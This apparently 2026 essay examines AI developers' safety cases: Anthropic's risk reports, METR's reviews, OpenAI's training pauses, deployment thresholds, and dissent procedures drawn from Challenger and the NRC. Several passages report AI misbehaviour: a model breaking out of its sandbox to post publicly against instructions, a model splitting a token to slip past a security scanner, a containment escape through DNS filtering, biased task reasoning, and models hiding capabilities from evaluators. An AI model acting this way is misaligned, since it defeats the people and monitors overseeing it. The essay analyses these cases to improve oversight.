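| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0018 |
| Total | 0.0006 | 0.0068 |

If models do have strong covert capabilities, the total risk is about 11 times as high, because a clean record is then weak evidence and safeguards are less likely to work. With these numbers, the overall risk would be about 0.0009 if "unlikely" means a 5% chance of such capabilities, and about 0.0018 if it means a 20% chance. A reader who misjudged what Anthropic meant by that word could therefore be wrong about the risk by a factor of two.

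Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Its evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly on tests that require them to reason without writing anything down, disguise their actions, or misbehave only at chosen moments. Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in these tests, though he still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. UK AISI later found that newer models are harder to monitor, which is a good reason to gather this evidence again for each new model.

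Reviewers should multiply the probabilities of an argument's steps as well as look for the weakest step, as part of Claim 5 shows. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause reversible harm inside the company would probably make several attempts, that some would take place where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent a catastrophe. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence is about 66% likely. If each is 80% likely, the total falls to about 41%, and the phrase "likely to be mitigated" is no longer accurate.

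Claim 6 applies only if Claim 3 is wrong. In that case, a model is pervasively misaligned and Anthropic has failed to notice, so Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safeguards would probably fail too. If they let through 90% of the harm in the middle row of the table instead of 40%, the total risk would rise from 0.0006 to 0.0011, even if Claim 1 were true. A reviewer should judge each safeguard assuming the earlier defences have failed, since that is when it would matter.

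Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7. If a developer chooses eight threats and then explains how it has dealt with them, its success is little evidence that it can handle threats it did not think of. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, for example, much of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was a side effect of the models pursuing other ends. Anthropic's threat model, however, concentrates on intentional harm. A fairer test would be to ask people who had not seen the list to propose threats, and count how many the existing safeguards would stop.

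### How the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run that assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. Anthropic published later reports when it introduced new models, and then began to cover several models in one report.

| Report | Models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
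| February 2026, on one model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026, company-wide | Anthropic's models at the time | Very low |
| 2026, on one model | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026, company-wide | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

A verbal grade can stay the same even when the estimated risk rises. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought the risk had risen and warned that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low, but it still graded the risk "very low". Someone who followed only the grades would have seen no change until August. Numerical ranges, even wide ones, would have shown the increase earlier.

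SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change in August to the cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz explains more precisely that Anthropic still concluded from the eight claims that the risks it had analysed were "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He agrees with the rating and adds that Claim 8 would have required it anyway, because the total risk can't be very low if the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

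However, Anthropic made the adjustment after the argument had finished, so readers can't tell which claim the incidents had weakened, or by how much. It would have been better to lower confidence in particular claims and revise the conclusion to match. Claim 2 was an obvious candidate, since Anthropic had not yet examined the transcripts of the UK AISI incident when it judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. In September, less than four weeks after the report came out, the company published its finding that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way to finish its tasks. That finding does not refute Claim 2, which is about catastrophic harm, but the claim needed re-examining.

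### What METR's reviews could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It let METR and an internal stress-testing team see all the removed text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

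METR (2026) reviewed the February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect misalignment, partly because of evaluation awareness. The assessment had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, and METR thought there might be more that nobody had found.

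METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence for an estimate made in March, but it could not have supported the decision to release the model, because it did not exist yet. Anthropic had planned to publish its report shortly after the launch. A developer that needs weeks of public use to complete its case for deployment has in effect presumed that the model was safe when deploying it.

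METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped METR from publishing it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

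Reviewers who have only a report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't tell whether the company overlooked a set of logs. For example, Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts of the fourth cybersecurity incident. Anthropic found them while assembling the raw files it had been asked to share with METR, and the finished write-up would not have revealed them.

A company's veto over reviews can also mislead readers about the reviews it doesn't block. If the company blocked the harshest ones, the published reviews would look favourable however bad the models were. Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR to work under different terms in future.

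By November, METR had much more access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but readers could see less of the evidence it relied on. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgement without being able to check it.

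In both the March and October reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion while finding fault with the case for it. A reviewer can do this without contradiction, because there may be good reasons the developer didn't give for thinking a model safe. But if the developer bears the burden of persuasion, the reviewer's agreement with the conclusion is not enough. Reviewers should record separately how risky they think the model is and whether the written case would justify that estimate on its own. For a coding agent, the developer should have to satisfy them on both.

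### OpenAI's plans for training and release

OpenAI wants to begin writing the case before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

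A developer who starts this early can still change the training if the case looks weak. But the model changes as training continues, so a case that was sound at the start of a run may not be sound a month later. Its scope should therefore include when someone must check it again.

In November, OpenAI described reviews at two later points, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before external release. It also made some claims that reviewers can test, such as that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A reviewer can issue halt orders without warning and time the response, but can't test a claim like "the risks are sufficiently minimised" in a comparable way. OpenAI has also invited four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to carry out assessments from inside the company.

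### Disagreement about the whole method

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases for the most dangerous systems, especially if those systems arrive soon. Ruling out a catastrophe with high confidence would take evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce, and a company racing its competitors may carry on without it. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence.

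That is plausible, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so, and may stop looking once the document is convincing. Greenblatt seems right about the top tier at least, since no existing method could meet the research director's threshold. However, a failed attempt at a safety case identifies the claim the developer could not support, and a decision-maker who deploys the model anyway can't pretend that the evidence was there.

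Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. They say AI developers tend to finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to deploy because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers base their argument for safety on decisions they made throughout the design, and test results are only one part of the case.

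They propose that developers identify hazards before building a system, keep a log of them, remove those they can and reduce the rest. A named person would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, a company may stop reducing a risk only when the effort of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In their worked example, the case against deceptive alignment includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

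Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document people use to rubber-stamp a decision they have already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for about thirty years. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

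A case that follows a model through its whole life would be harder to write as an afterthought. But AI developers mostly don't know which design decisions make a model safer, whereas aircraft engineers know this fairly well about engines. Anthropic, for example, found that mild biased reasoning in training failed to predict which of its models behaved worst. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer and that the field lacks the standards other industries rely on. Keeping the risk as low as practicable is also not enough if that risk is still too high for the proposed use.

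In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, therefore thinks outside investigators should begin by producing far more concrete evidence instead of checking the claims in a company's document. They would form hypotheses about the risk and look for creative ways to test them, as other scientists do.

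Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of this evidence as they can, for three reasons. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to do through private channels. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from speed, could help set standards. And readers could judge the investigators, so a company would gain less by hiring friendly investigators. METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, with an appendix on methods, although METR did not share its prompts or code.

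The redactions in METR's November assessment illustrate an obstacle to Cotra's proposal. Evidence about how fast a company's research is moving may also help its competitors move faster, which could make everyone less safe. Much of the evidence about alignment doesn't carry this risk. A company could start by publishing how many transcripts it searched, how many it could not search, and how often its tests missed models it had deliberately misaligned, since these figures wouldn't reveal how to train a more capable model.

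Even so, developers can't put off safety cases until the science matures, because they are already deploying models. Writing a case also helps them decide which evidence to look for. If Anthropic's argument depends mostly on Claim 1, experiments on covert capabilities are more useful than another round of ordinary behavioural tests. The developer can then publish the results, whether or not they support the claim.

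### How a case goes wrong

Some faults can't be found by reading the case for deployment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, about eleven months after the model's release. A reviewer could have found the argument for the classifiers entirely convincing and still missed this gap. The gap also supports Feakins and colleagues' view that a company's organisation matters more as its models become more capable.

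The table lists common faults, with the signs that a reviewer can look for and a way to respond.

| Fault | How it shows | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is too vague to be wrong | Two readers of "low" give estimates far apart | Ask for a numerical range and for a result that would change it |
| Evidence stands in for argument | A broad claim rests on a narrow test | Ask what the test would have shown if the claim were false |
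| Many claims share one assumption | Several estimates change when one claim fails | Ask for evidence that does not depend on that claim |
| The list of hazards is incomplete | Real incidents do not fit any listed pathway | Have outsiders propose hazards before they see the list |
| A safeguard exists only on paper | Nobody can produce recent records of it working | Trigger it without warning in every setting the case covers |
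| The search for problems was incomplete | A wider search finds more incidents | Compare the number of logs searched with the number that exist |
| The case is out of date | The model, its tools or its users have changed | Refuse to apply the case outside its scope |
| The decision came before the case | No draft ever led to a change of plan | Ask for earlier drafts and what the developer altered because of them |

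A developer can also test its reviewers by giving them some sound cases and some with a serious fault planted in them, such as missing logs or a test the model had seen in training. If the reviewers approve 90% of the sound cases and 30% of the faulty ones, they are only three times as likely to approve a sound case as a faulty one, and deploying a coding agent would require much stronger evidence than that.

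## Choosing what to do when the evidence falls short

When reviewers reject a case for deployment, they reject only one proposed use of the model. The developer can still propose narrower access, start with a small release, wait for more tests, retrain the model, or decide not to deploy it. Narrower access and small releases mainly reduce L, the loss if the model is misaligned. Tests change the estimate of p, the probability that the model is aligned, and retraining may change whether it is aligned.

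### Permissions that grow with proof

Teichman (2017) argues in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* that criminal penalties in practice generally rise with the probability that the defendant deserves them, although the law seems to offer only the full penalty or none. Legislators have created lesser offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter penalties, so a court that is fairly sure of someone's guilt can often convict them of one of these. A person caught outside a shop at night with a crowbar might be guilty of possessing burglar's tools. More evidence might prove attempted burglary, and still more might prove a completed burglary, with a stiffer penalty each time.

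A developer can likewise give a model more access as the evidence of its alignment gets stronger. The table below applies this to the coding agent, with B set to 1 and invented values for L. The last column shows how many independent passes are needed, starting from 95% confidence, on a test that 99% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones pass.

| What the agent may do | L | p must exceed | Passes needed |
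|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest changes for an engineer to make | 10 | 0.909 | 0 |
| Edit one project, with an engineer approving each change | 100 | 0.990 | 2 |
| Work with an employee's access | 1,000 | 0.999 | 3 |

At 95% confidence, giving the agent an employee's access has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −49.05. Confining it to one project cuts L to 100, but the expected value is still −4.05. Only the agent that suggests changes is worth deploying straight away, with an expected value of +0.45. That figure is too high because it assumes the full benefit, and an agent with less access is less useful. The agent that suggests changes would have to provide at least 53% of the full benefit to be worth deploying.

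Teichman points out that the law builds these discounts into the definitions of crimes rather than letting courts openly relax the standard of proof. Developers should likewise define both their levels of access and their thresholds before testing.

The comparison with criminal law is imperfect because limiting a model's access reduces harm less reliably than shortening an innocent person's prison sentence does. An agent confined to one project could still do most of the damage if that project is the monitoring software, and it might also break out of its limits. If it had a 10% chance of obtaining an employee's access, L would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190, almost double the intended 100.

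### What more testing is worth

Suppose the developer runs two independent tests of this kind and deploys the agent only if it passes both. An aligned agent does so about 98% of the time and a misaligned one 4% of the time. For the agent confined to one project, the expected value of this plan is

0.95 × 0.98 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.04 × 100 ≈ +0.73

before the cost of delay. With an employee's access, L is 1,000 and the same plan is worth about −1.07. So an agent that passes both tests should get the narrower access but not the full access.

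If misaligned agents passed each test 90% of the time, even the narrower use would have an expected value of about −3.1. The developer would need 18 independent passes to make it worthwhile, and the whole exercise would then be worth only about 0.04. Some of the time and money for those 18 tests would be better spent designing a test that misaligned models can't recognise.

Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.95 here, because it would let the developer deploy exactly when the agent was aligned. Two good tests provide about three quarters of that value for the narrower use. One test alone provides none of it, because deploying after a single pass would still have a slightly negative expected value. A developer that ran a test only if it could change the decision by itself would therefore never run the first one.

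A third pass would raise the value of full access to about +0.52. But the narrower use would then be worth +0.88 if it were just as useful, so full access is better only if narrowing the agent's access loses more than about 39% of the benefit.

Delay reduces these values. If B is the gain from six months of use, two months of testing loses a third of it. Assuming the delay doesn't change L, two good tests are still worth running for the narrower use if they take less than about 4.7 months.

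### Starting with a small release

A small release, with few copies of the model running, can reveal failures that tests missed. OpenAI found such failures this way in its internal model for long-running tasks. The model had been told to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), then posted the results publicly on GitHub. On another task, it split an access token into two disguised pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

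After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures, retrained the model, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. The company then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

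This is a good example of giving permission, withdrawing it and restoring part of it as the evidence changes, but the replays mostly tested for failures OpenAI already knew about. Keeping a release small also can't prevent every leak. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other people had already seen the model's method and used it in record-breaking entries to a public contest. That did no obvious damage, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

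A small release therefore reduces L when harm grows with the number of users or the length of use. It does little to reduce the harm from a single irreversible act, or from a misaligned model that behaves well until it has wider access.

### Retraining and refusal

An agent that fails at least one of the two tests is about 72% likely to be misaligned, even though the developer was initially 95% confident that it was aligned. The developer could retrain the agent, but retraining can teach it to pass the tests without aligning it. If retraining fixes half of all misaligned agents and only teaches the other half to pass, a retrained agent that passes both tests is still about 36% likely to be misaligned.

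The developer should keep some tests out of training and use them only on the finished model. However, OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests drawn from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging, although the company sees only the behaviour its monitors catch.

Refusing a deployment makes sense when no available restriction or test gives it a positive expected value. At present, that is probably true of using the model as the research director. The developer can refuse this use and still offer the model as a chat assistant, and the developer should say what new evidence would make it reconsider.

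OpenAI held back a release on 28 September 2026. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders can tell from this remark that OpenAI has a bar, but not how high it is or how far the model fell short.

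### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI had already slowed its work on Astra in early August. It could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, so it stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this pause to July, after the attack on Hugging Face.

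OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It let each research task resume once it met the new requirements, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used.

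OpenAI paused training again after a research model escaped containment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model got out through a gap in DNS filtering, which controls the internet addresses a program can look up. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

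Trying to break the new safeguards was a sensible way to decide whether to resume. But this tested containment, so it mainly supports a lower estimate of L and is much weaker evidence about whether the model that escaped was aligned. Outsiders also had to take some of OpenAI's repairs on trust. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described vulnerabilities they had found in an earlier review of the company's systems. One of these vulnerabilities could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

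On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided these models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

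Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This delays only the highest-stakes use, much as graded permissions would. Because the length of the wait is fixed, nobody can argue it down, but it also ends whether or not the evidence has improved.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long these measures delay AI progress. In a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The waits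 of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure only lost time. Anthropic's stated aim was better alignment and security, so a short delay could still be worthwhile if it produced them. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. When pretraining begins, Anthropic could answer the question better by publishing the standard it had set and the evidence that met it.

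### The argument from competition

The calculations above count lost benefits as the only harm from waiting. But a careful developer that holds back may let a careless one take the lead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe AI could be built safely. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

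The deployment formula can include this argument. Suppose waiting has a probability q of causing a rival to deploy a coding agent that it would otherwise have kept back. The rival is careless, so its agent is 10% likely to be misaligned, twice as likely as the careful developer's. The rival's deployment has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −99.1, so waiting is worth −99.1q instead of zero. Relative to this lower value, B rises by 99.1q and L falls by the same amount.

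| Chance that waiting causes the rival to deploy | B | L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 990 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 950 | 0.949 |

A developer with 95% confidence should give its agent full access only if the chance is above about 49.5%. The argument from competition can therefore justify a deployment that would otherwise be a very bad decision, but only with a very strong claim about what the rival would do. Even then, the developer should check whether an agent with narrower access would keep the rival out just as well.

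Often the rival will deploy regardless of what the careful developer does. The expected harm from the rival's deployment is then the same either way, so it cancels out, and B and L return to 1 and 1,000. This seems to describe companies only a few months apart fairly well.

Deploying can also make rivals hurry. If it raised the chance that the rival deploys by ten percentage points, B would fall by 9.9, to −8.9. Deploying would then do more harm than good even if the developer were certain its own agent was aligned. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

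RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses different numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping unilaterally is a bad bet. This argument holds if Anthropic's AI would replace the rival's. If both companies built AI, and the future went well only if both AIs turned out well, the chance would be 48%, assuming the two outcomes were independent. That is worse than the 60% chance if only the rival built it.

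Amodei's own strategy, the "Race to the Top", relies on changing what rivals do. Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices attracted them. If a rival is going to deploy anyway, persuading it to cut its agent's chance of misalignment from 10% to 5% is worth about 50. A public delay with a 2% chance of achieving this would fully offset B. However, Amodei thinks a company has more of this influence when it leads, which is also a reason not to fall behind.

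### Coordinated pauses and conditional promises

If all developers wait together, waiting no longer means losing the market to a careless rival, and the threshold returns to 0.999. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

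Politics is the main obstacle. Condon reports that in September Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be difficult.

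Lifland also doubts that regulators should currently pace AI by judging safety cases, and prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. An advantage of such a limit is that regulators could enforce it without interpreting ambiguous test results. But someone would eventually have to decide when to raise it, and would need a standard of proof to do so.

Until there is an agreement, a developer can make its standard depend on what its rivals do, as Anthropic already does for automated research. A company under pressure is more likely to keep a conditional promise than an unconditional one, because it requires less sacrifice. But a conditional promise also gives less protection, because the standard can fall just when competition is most intense.

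When a developer's promise to keep a threshold depends on what another developer does, the wording of that condition matters. If two developers each promise to keep a threshold of 0.999 as long as independent evaluators confirm that the other is doing so, neither falls behind the other by being careful. If each instead says it will relax its threshold whenever it believes the other has, a false rumour about one company's internal deployments could lower the standard at both.

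## How staff can act on a standard of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to close a gap quickly. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when hot gas had leaked badly past them. The overnight forecast was well below freezing.

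One NASA manager said he was appalled, and another, Lawrence Mulloy, objected to a contractor inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. The data were also ambiguous, because gas had leaked on a flight at 75°F too. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, during which a senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

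Lund told the presidential commission on the accident that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night his team ended up trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, gave the same account. The burden of persuasion had moved to the people with doubts without anyone announcing the change.

In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed the earlier flights, including the undamaged ones that the engineers had left out of their comparison. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13% or more at 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. Launching in the cold therefore added about 11 percentage points of risk, so it made sense only if losing the shuttle and its crew was less than about nine times as bad as waiting for a warmer day. The evidence was far more than enough to justify a delay, even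 though it fell far short of proving that the launch would fail.

After years of studying the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had broken no rules. They had seen O-ring damage on several flights, accepted it each time, and come to regard it as normal. If she is right, an agreed temperature limit for launches might have saved the crew, though more honest managers would not have.

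### Dissent procedures at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Seventeen years later, in January 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the damage. Managers dropped the request after finding nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. The accident board noted that the engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

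NASA then gave its engineers and safety staff a line of authority separate from the project managers and set up a formal dissent procedure. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on and their own positions, and the next level of management decides. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator.

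In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew of a damaged shuttle could take refuge on the space station. The two put their objections on record and did not appeal, and Discovery landed safely. The procedure worked well even though the dissenters lost, because one named person had to answer the objection and take responsibility. The safe landing does not show that they were wrong, since even a launch with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster usually ends safely.

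The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has two procedures for staff who disagree. An employee who won't approve a draft document can file a non-concurrence, and the employee's reasons then go with the document to the manager who signs it. An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already taken can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel, including one member chosen from names the employee suggests, reviews the opinion, and the employee can appeal the result.

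These procedures have a mixed record. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, argued in 1991 that the agency was too lenient about cracked tubes in steam generators. An independent advisory committee found merit in several of his concerns, but not until 2001. In 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC reviewed his opinion, judged the plant safe and rejected his appeal within about 14 months. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the agency, has reported that many employees who used the procedures thought doing so had hurt their careers.

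Nobody can count the accidents that either agency's procedures prevented. The procedures reliably produce a record and a named decision-maker, and they occasionally change a decision, but they don't remove the fear of speaking up. An AI developer that copied them would have to work much faster, because it might replace the model before an NRC panel could hold its first meeting.

### Before the results arrive

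The engineers at Thiokol had worried about the O-rings for months. In July 1985, Boisjoly had warned his managers in a memo that a failure could kill people. But Thiokol and NASA had not agreed on a minimum launch temperature, so Mulloy could treat the engineers' 53°F limit as a last-minute invention.

Staff at an AI developer can ask for three things in writing before testing starts: the standard of proof, who bears the burden, and which results would block deployment. For a coding agent, one short paragraph could cover all three. The agent needs a 0.999 probability of alignment, the product team has to show that it meets this standard, and any unexplained attempt to alter the monitoring software blocks deployment.

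An employee needs no evidence to ask the team to agree on a standard of proof, and a junior evaluator can ask without accusing anyone. If nobody replies, the evaluator can email the team a summary of the rules as they understand them and ask for corrections by a certain date. This email is weaker than an agreed rule, but it makes it harder to claim later that the threshold was always 0.99.

### At the review

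At the review, staff should ask which claim the decision depends on most, and what the tests would have shown if that claim were false. Employees who aren't reviewers can ask this too. Two questions are also easier for a busy executive to answer properly than a list of 15 complaints.

Staff can also ask about the burden of proof: "Are we deciding whether someone has shown that the agent is safe enough, or whether someone has shown that it isn't?" If anyone had asked Lund's group this during the break in the call, the managers would have had to admit that they had changed the rule.

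### How much evidence each step needs

If the answers are unsatisfactory, an employee can take several steps, some of which need much more evidence than others. The formula for deployment also works here. A step is worth taking when the probability that the concern is right is greater than C/(C + G), where C is the harm the step does if the concern is mistaken and G is the good it does if the concern is right.

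If an employee's question would take ten hours of colleagues' time but save 10,000 hours if the concern is right, it is worth raising even when the chance of being right is only 0.1%. Publishing internal documents requires stronger evidence because it may expose security weaknesses, help competitors and make the company more secretive. If a mistaken disclosure would do as much harm as a justified one would do good, the employee needs to be more than 50% sure that the concern is right before publishing.

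G includes only what a step adds beyond milder steps. If a regulator already has the documents and would probably fix the problem, publishing them adds little. If G fell to a tenth of C, the employee would have to be about 91% sure.

| Step | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| Ask a question | A gap in the argument, with no sign of harm |
| Record a dissent | A specific reason why the case does not meet its standard |
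| Decline to sign | Not believing the statement that needs the signature |
| Escalate | A serious objection that the decision-maker has not answered |
| Report a breach of policy | Documents or first-hand knowledge suggesting that someone broke a written rule, even if no harm followed |
| Go to a regulator | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a serious danger or a breach of the law that the company won't deal with |
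| Disclose publicly | Strong evidence of a grave danger that outsiders can check, when other routes have failed or would take too long |
| Resign | A judgement that staying would do less good than leaving |

Staff who dissent need only argue that the case for deployment fails its standard, which is a much weaker claim than that the model is misaligned. Someone who thinks the coding agent is 99% likely to be aligned should still object to deploying it, because the standard is 99.9%.

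A staff member's refusal to sign stops a decision only if the rules require that person's signature. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. After McDonald told the commission investigating the accident what had happened, Thiokol demoted him. When members of Congress protested, the company gave him a senior role in redesigning the booster.

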